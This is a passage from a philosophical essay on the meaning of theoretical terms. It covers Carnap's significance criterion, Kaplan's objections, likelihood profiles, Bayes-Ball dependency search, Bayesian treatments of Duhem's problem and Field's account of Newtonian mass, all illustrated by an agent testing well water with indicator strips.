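Now apply this to a single dip at the well. Let "safe" (said of the water) and "good" (said of a box of strips) be theoretical terms, and let "blue" be an observation term. Suppose the only correspondence rule is

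$$(\text{safe} \land \text{good}) \to \text{blue}.$$

If $K$ is empty, the agent can try "the water is safe" as $S_M$. Together with the rule, this sentence implies only that the strip will turn blue if the box is good, which is not an observation sentence. "The water is not safe" implies even less. So "safe" can't come first in a sequence, and for the same reason, neither can "good".

The result changes if the agent also accepts a rule that strips from a good box turn red in the control solution. "Good" then passes with $K$ empty, because "the box is good", together with the rules, implies something about the control test that the rules don't imply alone. "Safe" is also significant, but it passes only once "good" is in $K$, with "the box is good" as $S_K$, "the water is safe" as $S_M$ and "the strip turns blue" as $S_O$.

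Carnap had earlier hoped for a more direct link between theoretical terms and observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* gives his 1930s example of "soluble in water": if you put something in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The test condition here is that the thing is in water, which you can see. At the well, the corresponding condition is that the strips are good, which the agent can't see. By 1956 Carnap thought most theoretical terms had only this looser connection with observation.

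The criterion gives a yes or no, but translating the concept requires knowing what it predicts. The sentences the agent finds while applying the criterion contain that information, and the agent can keep them as a list of entries such as "given a good box, safe water turns the strip blue".

Carnap accepts the prediction thesis, since his definition makes a term significant only relative to $T$ and $C$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him making the same point as early as 1934, and concludes that Quine's attack on the weaker form of reductionism does not apply to Carnap's later work. Carnap also holds that you can still isolate the contribution of one term once the rest of the theory is in place.

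### Splitting a term in two

Kaplan's best-known objection to the criterion is that you can replace a significant term throughout the theory with two new terms, neither of which is significant. He calls this replacement deoccamization, because it multiplies entities in the way that Ockham's razor forbids. If the original rule was "if $g$, then $P$", with $P$ observable, the new rule is "if $g_1$ and $g_2$, then $P$". Neither $g_1$ nor $g_2$ alone implies $P$, so each could pass the criterion only after the other had. As Kaplan puts it, the sequence of terms has no beginning. Yet the split theory still implies every connection between observations that the old one did, so it seems wrong that all its terms should lose their significance.

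You might try to save $g_1$ by adding the converse rule, that $P$ never occurs unless both $g_1$ and $g_2$ hold. "Not $g_1$" would then imply "not $P$", and $g_1$ would pass. But a more thorough split defeats this as well. Lutz gives an example, related to a method of James Van Cleve's, in which an observable property $B$ is present exactly when a certain combination of four theoretical properties is:

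$$B \leftrightarrow \big[(A_1 \land A_2) \lor (A_3 \land A_4)\big].$$

If $A_1$ is true, $B$ still depends on the other terms, and if $A_1$ is false, $B$ may still occur because of $A_3$ and $A_4$. The same is true of each of the four terms, so none of them can start a sequence.

The well example had the same structure as Kaplan's contrived-looking split even before the control solution was introduced. "Safe" and "good" together predicted blue, but neither predicted anything alone, although nobody had made them by splitting a simpler term. Kaplan's objection therefore applies whenever two beliefs yield a prediction only in combination, which for Quine is the ordinary case.

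The same thing can happen when an agent changes its world model. Suppose the new model has one variable for "free of germs" and another for "free of poisons", and its only rule about the strips is that a good strip turns blue when both are true. Neither variable alone has the predictive role that "safe" had, but the two together do. If the agent tests the variables one at a time for that role, it won't find it.

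In 1976, Richard Creath proposed a repair that lets the criterion admit a set of terms together, provided that no smaller part of the set could pass by itself. "Safe" and "good" then pass together even without a control solution. "Blessed" can't be added to the set, because the other two pass without it. This seems to be the natural fix, but it gives up some of what Carnap had kept, since the smallest unit with predictive content may now be a pair of terms or a larger group.

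Lutz thinks Carnap's criterion was already too weak and that Creath's repair makes it weaker. But he finds the first step of the repair, which tests a whole set of terms at once, more promising than the sequences built on it.

James Justus has answered Kaplan differently, by denying that a split should preserve significance. He cites Clark Glymour's observation that physicists distrust theories with redundant quantities, and splitting a term for no reason would add such a quantity. This is a fair reply about $g_1$ and $g_2$, but it doesn't help with "safe" and "good", which are not redundant. The agent wants the water to be safe and has no such wish about the strips.

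### Terms that pass too easily

Kaplan also showed that adding definitions can make insignificant terms significant. Suppose the agent's language contains the word "blessed", which no rule connects with anything observable, and a rule that water containing salt tastes salty. We can then define water as "charmed" if it is blessed and the box of strips is good, and as "seasoned" if it either is not blessed or contains salt.

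"Charmed" passes first, because if the water is charmed, the box is good, and a good box implies a red strip in the control solution. "Seasoned" passes next, because water that is charmed and seasoned must be blessed and so must contain salt, which lets the agent expect a salty taste. Once "seasoned" is admitted, "blessed" passes too, since water that is blessed and seasoned also contains salt. "Blessed" now counts as significant, even though the agent has learned nothing about the well.

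Carnap could reply that he meant the criterion only for primitive terms, those that the theory does not define. Kaplan admits this, and says it is interesting to learn that there was a good reason for the restriction. But he points to another of Carnap's proposals, on which adding sentences of this form to a theory produces one that is equivalent to the original by meaning alone, even if the new words are treated as primitive. So the enlarged theory should not have more significant terms than the original. An agent with a learned world model is in a worse position than Carnap, because the model need not indicate which variables are primitive.

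Lutz finds another weakness, which doesn't depend on definitions. His example, adapted to the well, has two postulates: if a strip turns blue, the water is reactive; and if the strip does not turn blue and the water is reactive, the water is blessed. "Reactive" passes because water that isn't reactive won't turn the strip blue. Once "reactive" has passed, "blessed" passes too, because reactive water that isn't blessed must turn the strip blue.

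But the agent could never learn from a strip whether the water is blessed. If the strip turns blue, the second postulate doesn't apply. If it stays white, the second postulate implies only that the water is blessed if it is reactive, and a white strip doesn't show whether it is reactive. Lutz concludes that the full criterion, with its sequences of terms, is close to trivial. So a valued concept can pass Carnap's test even if observations don't constrain where it applies.

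### Adding probabilities

Strips are not perfectly reliable, so "safe and good, therefore blue" is too strong for any real well. Carnap knew that theories often have looser links to observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his example of a correspondence rule by which a theoretical state leads to an observable event with probability 0.8. Lutz remarks that working this out would also have generalised the criterion of significance, but the 1956 paper only hints at it.

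For sentences there is a simple probabilistic counterpart. Given background assumptions $\vartheta$, a sentence $\sigma$ is confirmable if some observation sentence $\beta$ would raise its probability:

$$P(\sigma \mid \beta \land \vartheta) > P(\sigma \mid \vartheta).$$

Lutz proves that a sentence is confirmable in this sense exactly when it is disconfirmable, provided the observation language contains the negation of each of its sentences. For example, if a blue strip would make the agent more confident that the water is safe, a strip that isn't blue must make it less confident, because its confidence after each of the two possible results has to average out to its present confidence.

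The likelihood ratio measures how much difference an observation makes. For a blue strip,

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{blue})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{blue})} = \frac{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Seeing blue favours "safe" if the ratio is above 1 and "unsafe" if it is below 1.

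Suppose that a good strip turns blue with probability 0.95 in safe water and 0.05 in unsafe water. A bad strip turns blue half the time whatever the water is like. Whether the strips are good is independent of whether the water is safe. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that they are good, then

$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{safe}) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905,$$

$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{unsafe}) = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.095,$$

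and the likelihood ratio is about 9.5. Other beliefs about the strips give very different ratios. The last row of the table is for an agent that is certain the manufacturer reversed the colours, so that strips which otherwise work well turn blue in unsafe water.

| Belief about the strips | P(blue if safe) | P(blue if unsafe) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
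| 0.9 chance of good | 0.905 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 chance of good | 0.725 | 0.275 | 2.6 |
| Certainly bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certainly reversed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the second row, an agent that starts at even odds and sees blue ends up 90.5% confident that the water is safe. In the last row, the same agent ends up 5% confident. The water and the word "safe" are the same across the rows. A blue strip can be good evidence of safety, no evidence at all or strong evidence of danger, depending on what the agent believes about the strips. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that "the water is safe" has its own fixed range of confirming experiences.

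### Averaged and conditional profiles

The agent could record what "safe" predicts in two ways. An averaged profile gives the probability of each observation if the water is safe and if it is unsafe, averaged over everything else the agent is unsure about. In the second row of the table, the averaged profile for blue is the pair (0.905, 0.095). A conditional profile gives a separate pair for each state of the strips: (0.95, 0.05) for good ones, (0.5, 0.5) for bad ones and (0.05, 0.95) for reversed ones.

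Writing $a$ for a state of the strips, the averaged probability of an observation $o$ in safe water is

$$P(o \mid \text{safe}) = \sum_a P(o \mid \text{safe}, a)\, P(a \mid \text{safe}).$$

The conditional profile contains only the first factor in each term of the sum. The second factor is the agent's opinion about the strips, so the averaged profile changes whenever that opinion does. If the control test convinces the agent that the box is good, the likelihood ratio for blue rises from 9.5 to 19, although the agent has learned nothing about the water. The conditional profile stays as it was. (Which of them would keep the agent's value stable is a further question.)

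In the example, the second factor is the same for safe and unsafe water because the strips' quality is independent of the water. If unsafe water tends to ruin strips, the averaged profile changes again. With a 0.9 chance of good strips in safe water but only 0.5 in unsafe water, the probability of blue in unsafe water rises to 0.275 and the ratio falls to about 3.3. The conditional profile does not change, but it is now incomplete, because learning that the water is safe also gives the agent evidence about the state of the strips.

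Averaging can also hide how observations fit together. Suppose that the agent dips two strips from one box, which is either all good or all bad, with a 0.9 chance of good. One blue strip has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so you might expect two to have a ratio of $9.5^2$, or about 90. That would be right for strips from two independent boxes. For a single box, the correct ratio is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2}{0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2} \approx 31,$$

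because two blue strips might both come from a bad box. An agent that keeps only the averaged profile for one strip can't recover this number. It would need averaged probabilities for whole sequences of observations, or a conditional profile together with its opinion of the box.

The averaged profile avoids both of Kaplan's problems. "Safe" can pass without "good" passing first, because blue is more likely in safe water than in unsafe water as long as the agent gives some probability to the strips being good and none to their being reversed. If "blessed" is independent of everything the agent can observe, its likelihood ratio is 1 for every observation. Defining "charmed" and "seasoned" doesn't change that, because definitions don't alter the probabilities of anything the agent could already describe.

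The problem with definitions also arises for conditional profiles. Suppose that one well in five contains salt, whether or not it is blessed, and that water tastes salty exactly when it contains salt. Let the agent list separate predictions for "seasoned" water, defined as water that is either not blessed or contains salt. Among seasoned wells, a blessed one is certain to taste salty and an unblessed one has a 0.2 chance, so "blessed" gets a likelihood ratio of 5. Being definable is therefore not enough to make a state legitimate in a conditional profile. "Good strip" seems legitimate and "seasoned" doesn't, presumably because the quality of a strip helps to determine its colour, whereas "seasoned" merely selects wells in a way that links blessing to salt.

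If a "good" strip means one that turns blue 95% of the time in safe water, then the first number in its pair is true by definition. The agent learns nothing about safe water from that number unless it can recognise a good strip in another way, such as by the control test. Carnap's requirement that "good" pass before "safe" reflects this.

Someone who uses the averaged profile can say that "safe" makes a definite difference to what the agent expects now, without adding a condition about the strips. But the content of "safe" then depends partly on the agent's opinion of the strips, and therefore on the beliefs behind that opinion, which may include beliefs about the manufacturer, the age of the box and the heat in the storeroom. The result is closer than it appears to Quine's picture, in which a change of mind about one thing alters what a distant statement predicts. It falls short of content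 holism, because beliefs with no bearing on the strips make no difference.

Using the conditional profile means accepting the prediction thesis, since each of its pairs depends on a state of the strips, but the content of "safe" no longer depends on which state the agent thinks is actual. A follower of Quine can still point out that the pairs come from the agent's theory. For example, the 0.95 for good strips might arise because one safe well in twenty is alkaline, and good strips always stay white in alkaline water and always turn blue in other safe water. Once the agent learns this, it can replace 0.95 with a separate entry for each kind of water. The old entry was then an average, and its value depended on how common the agent believed alkaline wells to be.

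## Finding how much of the theory a prediction needs

An entry such as 0.95 might depend on a handful of the agent's beliefs or, as Quine's early statements suggest, on all of them. An agent with an explicit model can check by looking for each prediction's supporting cluster, the smallest set of beliefs that yields the prediction when added to the statement about the valued concept. This is roughly what Quine later meant by a cluster with "critical semantic mass".

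### Removing beliefs one at a time

The search is simplest when the prediction follows deductively. Suppose the agent wants to know what it needs, besides "the water is safe", to predict that a strip will look blue. Its other beliefs are:

- a working strip dipped in safe water looks blue in good light;
- this strip works;
- the light is good;
- there are eight planets.

The agent removes one belief at a time and checks whether the prediction still follows. If it does, the agent leaves that belief out; otherwise, the agent puts it back. This process removes the belief about planets and keeps the other three.

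One pass through the list is enough, because adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid. If the agent can't derive "blue" from its other beliefs without "this strip works", it can't do so from fewer of them. A thousand beliefs therefore require a thousand checks, although in a rich language there may be no procedure guaranteed to finish each check.

The agent should also try removing "the water is safe". If it believes that someone has soaked the strip in blue dye, it can predict blue whether or not the water is safe. Carnap's clause (e) excluded such cases.

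After one pass, no remaining belief can be removed without losing the prediction, but this may not be the only such set, or the smallest. Suppose the agent has two separate reasons to think that the strip works: it passed a control test, and the manufacturer had inspected it. Either reason is enough, so the agent keeps whichever it tries to remove last. If a prediction takes ten steps and either of two different beliefs could support each step, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such sets. A holist could fairly say that "the beliefs this prediction depends on" is then ambiguous, but none of the 1,024 sets includes beliefs about the planets.

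The result also depends on how the agent divides up its beliefs. If it stores "this strip works and there are eight planets" as a single belief, it can't remove the claim about the planets without losing the claim about the strip. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, uses a definition from Schippers and Schurz that helps here. They break a hypothesis into content elements, which are consequences of it that meet two conditions. First, a content element is not equivalent to a conjunction of simpler statements, so the agent has to split the belief about the strip and the planets in two. Second, it contains no predicates that you could replace with others without making the inference invalid. This excludes consequences like "this strip works or the Moon is hollow", because you could replace "hollow" with any other predicate.

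### Following the dependencies in a probabilistic model

This method doesn't carry over directly to probabilities, because a new belief can undermine a probabilistic prediction. An agent that assigns blue a probability of 0.905 in safe water will lower it to 0.5 on learning that the strips are bad. The prediction thesis also implies that the agent can't leave the strips out. It is better to ask which probabilities in its model could affect the answer.

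A belief network makes this question easier to answer. It represents each variable as a node in a graph and has an arrow from one variable to another when the model specifies the second variable's probabilities in terms of the first. The first is then a parent of the second, and the second is its child. Every variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the appropriate entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

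$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_j P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j).$$

Here is a small network for the well. Heat in the storeroom can ruin strips, and the last line is an unrelated belief about planets.

$$\text{heat} \to \text{good} \to \text{control}$$

$$\text{safe} \to \text{blue} \leftarrow \text{good}$$

$$\text{safe} \to \text{illness}$$

$$\text{planets} \to \text{telescope}$$

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones that are there, because they imply conditional independence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if

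$$P(X \mid Y, Z) = P(X \mid Z),$$

so that once you know $Z$, learning $Y$ tells you nothing more about $X$. In the network, heat affects a strip's colour only by affecting its quality. An agent that already knows whether the strips are good can't improve its prediction of the colour by asking how hot the storeroom was.

Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, gives a procedure for finding which tables a calculation might require. You imagine a ball that starts at the variable you want to predict and moves along the arrows in either direction. For variables that their parents do not completely determine, the rules are:

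- If the ball reaches an unobserved variable from one of its children, send it on to all the parents and all the children.
- If it reaches an unobserved variable from a parent, send it on to all the children.
- If it reaches an observed variable from a parent, send it back to all the parents.
- If it reaches an observed variable from a child, stop it there.

The ball starts as if it had come from a child, and it uses each arrow at most once in each direction. Whenever a rule sends it from a variable to that variable's parents, you mark the variable, even if it has no parents. At the end, the marked variables are those whose tables you might need.

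To find what "safe" predicts about the strip, the agent treats "safe" as observed and starts the ball at "blue". The ball goes to both parents. It stops at "safe", but "good" is unobserved, so the ball continues from there up to "heat" and down to "control". Then it has nowhere new to go. The marked variables are "blue", "good" and "heat", so the agent may need to know how the colour depends on the water and the strips, how the strips depend on heat, and how likely it is that the storeroom got hot. It doesn't need to know how the control test works. Shachter showed that the agent needs no information about variables the ball doesn't visit, and the ball never reaches "illness", "planets" or "telescope".

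Treating other variables as known changes the list:

| Known | Tables the agent may need to predict blue |
|---|---|
| Safe | Blue, good, heat |
| Safe, and the control result | Blue, good, heat, control |
| Safe, and whether the strips are good | Blue |

The first row corresponds to the averaged profile and the last to the conditional profile. The agent needs only one table to calculate an entry in the conditional profile, so it can ignore the storeroom as well as the planets.

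We can also use the graph to reason from the strip back to the water. Before the agent dips a strip, the quality of the strips is irrelevant to whether the water is safe. A ball that starts at "safe" goes down to the unobserved "blue" and stops there, because "blue" has no children. Once the agent has seen the colour, the ball bounces off "blue" and up to "good". Beliefs about the water and the strips were independent, but now depend on each other because the safety of the water and the quality of the strips both help to explain the colour. In this network, this is how a test affects several beliefs at once, and it affects only beliefs connected by paths the ball can take.

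Shachter's procedure lists every table that a prediction could need under at least one choice of numbers, so with particular numbers it may need fewer. In one of Shachter's examples, you win a prize if two coins match. The prize depends on both coins, but if both are fair, seeing just one doesn't change your chance of winning. Similarly, suppose the agent thinks its strips are equally likely to be good or to have their colours reversed. A blue strip is then no evidence about the water, although it would be strong evidence if the agent knew which kind of strip it had. As Quine would expect, two beliefs can be decisive together even if neither is informative alone. The agent can still find such a pair because the graph connects the two beliefs.

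The procedure takes time at most proportional to the size of the graph, and it does not explore the parts that the ball can't reach.

The cluster can still be large. If the heat of the storeroom depended on the season, and the season on the Earth's orbit, the ball would climb to the orbit, and information about the orbit would help to predict the colour of a strip. The agent can cut this chain by measuring the heat, because an observed variable stops a ball that comes from its children. The agent can also summarise everything above "good" in one number, such as a 0.9 chance that the strips are good, and forget where the number came from.

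A holist might point out, correctly, that leaving out an arrow from planets to strips already expresses a belief about planets, namely that they make no difference to the agent's strips. This is a version of the legalism that Quine later thought uninteresting. But the agent can keep that belief while it changes its mind about how many planets there are, what they are made of or whether they exist.

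### Testing one part of a theory

Even a small cluster has several members, and Duhem denied that an experiment could single one of them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his example. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that light was a stream of particles. Their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, while the rival wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem insisted that this result refuted only the system as a whole from which the particle theorists had derived their prediction. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have kept the particles and built a different optics around them.

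Verhaegh quotes Clark Glymour's observation that scientists claim to have tested certain hypotheses within a complex theory but not others. Glymour's account of how this is possible is called bootstrapping. Scientists use some of the theory's hypotheses to calculate, from their observations, the quantities that appear in another hypothesis. They then check whether the calculated values agree with that hypothesis.

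For example, suppose the agent has a chart that converts the shade of a strip into a number of germs per glass. It wants to test the hypothesis that the number of villagers who fall ill each week is proportional to the number of germs. In the first week the chart gives 100 germs and four people fall ill, so if the hypothesis is true, there is one illness for every 25 germs. In the second week the chart gives 200 germs, so the agent predicts eight illnesses. Eight would support the hypothesis and three would count against it. Although the agent assumes the hypothesis to work out the ratio, the test isn't circular, because the number of illnesses in the second week could still differ from the prediction.

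This test checks only part of the theory. If the chart gave ten times as many germs for every shade, the agent would calculate one illness for every 250 germs and would still predict eight illnesses in the second week, so the test can't be used to check the chart's scale. The prediction does depend on the ratios between shades, because a shade that the chart counts as twice as many germs has to mean twice as many. If only three villagers fell ill, the agent could suspect the chart. It could check the chart by counting germs under a microscope, but it would then have to rely on its beliefs about microscopes.

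Bootstrapping doesn't refute the prediction thesis, because Glymour's tests are always relative to the hypotheses used in the calculation. But the tests let us identify those hypotheses and look for a second test that uses different ones.

#### Sober's pregnancy test

Elliott Sober goes further. In an abstract of his views, he claims that holism about testing is false and does not follow from the logical point about auxiliary assumptions. In his example, which Verhaegh recounts, a woman uses a pregnancy test. Sober accepts that she needs assumptions about how the test detects pregnancy to predict its result, but he says she learns nothing about them from the result, so whatever it is, her confidence in the test's reliability should not change. She might reasonably suspect a false positive, but it would take a very different experiment to find out how reliable such tests are.

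Verhaegh again replies that Quine's thesis concerns only logic, so Quine could agree that the woman would be unreasonable to blame the test. Quine thought scientists regard an experiment as a test of one hypothesis because that is the one they were wondering about and are ready to give up.

This defense makes Quine's thesis rather modest. The agent at the well wants to know how much to change each of its beliefs, and Quine's maxims of simplicity and minimal change don't provide numbers. Late in life he wrote that nobody knew how to measure either maxim or weigh one against the other, and that there was no hope of a mechanical procedure for choosing the best hypothesis.

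### Dividing the blame

Bayesians have a mechanical procedure for dividing the blame for a failed prediction among hypotheses, at least for an agent that already has probabilities. *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1979) applies it to a roughly historical example and finds that a refuted prediction can have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the core of a theory, because most of the blame falls on other hypotheses. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) presents more cases in which the evidence bears directly only on a conjunction of hypotheses, and calculates how the probability of each hypothesis must change.

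In the well example, suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.8 that the water is safe and, independently, 0.9 that the strips are good. It uses the strip probabilities from before. It dips a strip, which stays white.

| Water and strips | Prior | P(white) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, good | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Safe, bad | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Unsafe, good | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 |
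| Unsafe, bad | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.257, which is the probability the agent gave to a white strip. Dividing by this total gives the new probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{white}) = \frac{0.036 + 0.040}{0.257} \approx 0.30,$$

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{white}) = \frac{0.036 + 0.171}{0.257} \approx 0.81.$$

Both beliefs lose some support, but the belief about the water loses much more. They are also no longer independent. If the agent learns that the strips were bad, its confidence in the belief about the water returns to 0.8, since a bad strip's colour is no evidence about the water. If it learns that the strips were good, that confidence falls to about 0.17.

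How the agent divides the blame depends on its priors:

| Prior for safe | Prior for good | Safe after a white strip | Good after a white strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the agent sees the same white strip and draws almost the opposite conclusion, blaming the strips and hardly doubting the water. Dorling found this same pattern. The middle row matches what Sober says about the pregnancy test, since the agent's confidence in its strips doesn't change, but only because the agent started at even odds that the water was safe, which made white equally likely from good strips and bad ones. An agent that was fairly sure the water was safe should become a little more suspicious of its strips. Sober's claim also holds if the woman already knows exactly how often such tests go wrong, because a surprising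 result may then make her doubt the result but not the error rate.

A holist will count the priors as part of the surrounding theory, since they rest on the agent's other beliefs. The Bayesian calculation shows how much the result depends on them and how quickly that dependence shrinks as the agent makes more tests. Suppose the agent in the last row keeps testing with strips from new boxes, each with an independent 0.6 chance of being good. After five white strips from five boxes, its probability that the water is safe is about 0.19. Two agents with very different priors can therefore come to agree, provided they agree about how strips behave and that the quality of each box is independent of the others.

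Some philosophers don't think this solves Duhem's problem. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that the Bayesian reconstruction brings us no closer to knowing which hypothesis we ought to blame, even though scientists often manage to find out. The last row of the table shows why someone might say this, since the calculation will assign blame foolishly if an agent has a foolish prior about its strips. Hartmann (2024) considers Bayesianism a progressive research programme in the methodology of science, but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, the philosopher whose views it was meant to support.

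#### Strevens's simplification

Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, complains that the standard solution begs the question against people who think that the problem has no solution. His alternative relies on a simplification. If the evidence refutes the conjunction of a hypothesis $H$ and an auxiliary assumption $A$, he considers only the effect of learning that they are not both true:

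$$P(H \mid \neg(H \land A)) = \frac{P(H)\,[1 - P(A \mid H)]}{1 - P(H \land A)}.$$

You no longer need to know the probability of the evidence under every combination of $H$ and $A$. The formula also sensibly implies that the more confident you are in the auxiliary assumption, the more a failed prediction lowers your confidence in the hypothesis.

Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited*, object that the simplification is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The well shows what can go wrong. With priors of 0.8 and 0.9, the formula gives

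$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{0.08}{0.28} \approx 0.29, \qquad P(\text{good}) = \frac{0.18}{0.28} \approx 0.64.$$

The figure for the water is close to the 0.30 from the full calculation, but the figure for the strips is well below 0.81. Part of the reason is that the formula treats a white strip only as a sign that the water and the strips can't both be all right. A white strip is nearly certain if good strips meet unsafe water, but only an even chance if the strips are bad, so it also favours the first explanation. Even if a white strip completely ruled out good strips in safe water, the formula would be right about both beliefs only if a white strip were equally likely in the three remaining cases.

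So the agent can't divide the blame properly if it knows only which cluster failed. It also needs the probability of the observation for each combination of the cluster's members, which a conditional profile contains.

### Confirming a whole and confirming its parts

These calculations assume that the agent already has a probability for what it will observe in each case. Boge argues that for the more general hypotheses of science, the parts of a hypothesis can be so dependent on each other that evidence can bear on them only through the whole hypothesis. The main example is Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of classical electromagnetism. Taken as a claim about the world, they imply that fields of a certain mathematical kind exist and that these fields stand in certain relations. A measurement of the magnetism near a wire can support the two claims together. But on its own, the claim that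 such fields exist doesn't make any instrument reading more likely than another, and neither does the claim that *something* satisfies the equations.

Boge finds the same pattern in plate tectonics. The jigsaw-like fit of the continents is evidence for large rigid plates only if you also assume that the plates move. This holism arises within a single hypothesis, and adding auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments, makes the problem worse.

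The trouble comes from a simple fact about probability. If $H$ implies $C$, then $H$ can't be more probable than $C$, whatever the evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) \le P(C \mid E).$$

If the evidence never raises the probability of $C$, the probability of $H$ can never exceed the prior probability of $C$. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the water being blessed, and nothing it can observe bears on this. Its probability for "the water is safe and blessed" starts at $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. A blue strip raises the probability of "safe" to about 0.97 and that of the conjunction to about 0.29, but more blue strips can't raise the conjunction above 0.3.

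A scientific realist, who believes that successful theories are at least roughly true, will want to say that success confirms a theory's parts as well as the whole. Boge accepts this only under certain conditions, two of which come from Gerhard Schurz. The first is a probabilistic version of removing beliefs one at a time. The other parts of the hypothesis must not make the evidence just as probable on their own. "Blessed" fails this condition because "safe" makes a blue strip just as likely on its own. The second excludes parts that merely say some value exists, when scientists choose the value to fit the data and could have fitted any other data equally well. Boge adds that there must be no rival hypothesis that lacks the part and gets at least as much support from the same evidence.

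Boge thinks this last condition usually fails. All the known evidence for the classical theory also supports quantum electrodynamics, which replaces the classical fields with quantum operators. Models in which the plates deform slightly do at least as well as models with perfectly rigid plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this contrastive underdetermination, because the evidence leaves a choice between rival theories. It distinguishes this from holist underdetermination, the problem of working out which assumption is wrong when a prediction fails. If rivals like these are common, Boge concludes, the evidence doesn't entitle us to believe a general hypothesis more strongly than we already believed its least probable part.

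Some realists respond that we should believe only the parts that survive when one theory replaces another. Maxwell's equations, for instance, keep their form in quantum electrodynamics. Boge replies that the surviving formula makes no predictions until someone says what kind of thing it describes, so observations can't confirm the formula on its own. The realist would have to treat its survival as evidence, which is a fact about the history of physics rather than about electricity. Boge is reluctant to count such facts as confirmation and recommends that scientists accept the equations as something to work with, without believing they are true.

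This argument is open to challenge where Boge considers a part "in isolation". An agent with a complete probabilistic model never has to do that, because it can average over everything else to get a probability for every observation given any one part. Evidence can then raise the probability of the part. A blue strip raises the probability of "safe" even though "safe" implies nothing about strips without further beliefs. Boge does not regard every increase in probability as confirmation, and could say that the averages merely reflect the agent's prior opinions. But the agent at the well can test those opinions separately. It can dip strips in the control solution without knowing anything about the water, and watch for illness in the village without using a strip. Nobody has a comparable way to check that electromagnetic fields exist without supposing something about how they behave.

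## Choosing which old beliefs the translation must keep

Once the agent at the well knows which old beliefs lay behind its predictions about safe water, it can search the new model for something that fits all of them. It may find nothing, because a better model usually contradicts some of what the agent used to believe. Suppose it used to believe that water makes people ill if and only if it is unsafe, and that whether water is safe doesn't depend on who drinks it. Then it learns that the villagers, who have drunk from the well since childhood, have become immune to its germs, but that the same water makes visitors ill.

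Nothing in the new model fits both beliefs. If the agent keeps the link with illness, "safe" becomes a relation between water and a drinker, and the well is safe for villagers but not for visitors. If it keeps the belief that safety is the same for everybody, "safe" might mean that the water contains nothing that could make anyone ill, and then the well is unsafe even though no villager gets ill from it. An agent that looks after only the villagers would leave the well alone under the first translation and boil the water under the second.

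Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a choice with the same structure, which concerns what Newton meant by "mass".

### Two candidates for Newtonian mass

In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no quantity has both properties. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) discusses two quantities that have one each. Rest mass, or proper mass, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. If $m$ is the rest mass, $v$ the speed and $c$ the speed of light, then the relativistic mass, in the form that Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, gives, is

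$$M = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

In special relativity, a body's momentum is $Mv$, where $M$ is its relativistic mass. Newton's word "mass" therefore translates as relativistic mass if we keep his belief that momentum is mass times velocity, and as rest mass if we keep his belief that mass is the same for every observer.

At 0.6 of the speed of light, the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$, so $M = 1.25m$. Suppose you weigh a body at rest and get one kilogram. Then it flies past you at that speed, and you divide its measured momentum by its velocity. Newton would have expected one kilogram again, but you get 1.25 kilograms.

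At everyday speeds the difference between the two quantities is negligible. For a one-tonne car at 30 metres per second, it is about five billionths of a gram. Even at the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by only about five parts in a billion. A translator who looks for whatever makes the same predictions as Newton's "mass" will therefore find that both candidates fit nearly everything Newton could observe. The candidates differ more for faster bodies, but Newton's predictions are wrong there, so neither candidate can match all of them.

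The choice would matter a great deal to an agent that wanted to own as much mass as possible. If it translates "mass" as relativistic mass, it can gain 25% by accelerating its hoard to 60% of the speed of light. It could also leave the hoard where it is and fly past it at that speed, because only the relative motion matters. If the agent instead adds up the rest masses of the things it owns, neither plan gains it anything.

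### When a word partly refers to two things

Field denied that Newton must have meant one of these quantities, even one we can no longer identify. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, there is no determinate fact about which one Newtonians referred to, and we should say that their word partially referred to both. Field called this partial denotation.

He could still say which Newtonian sentences are true. You read a sentence twice, once taking "mass" to mean relativistic mass throughout and once taking it to mean rest mass throughout. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

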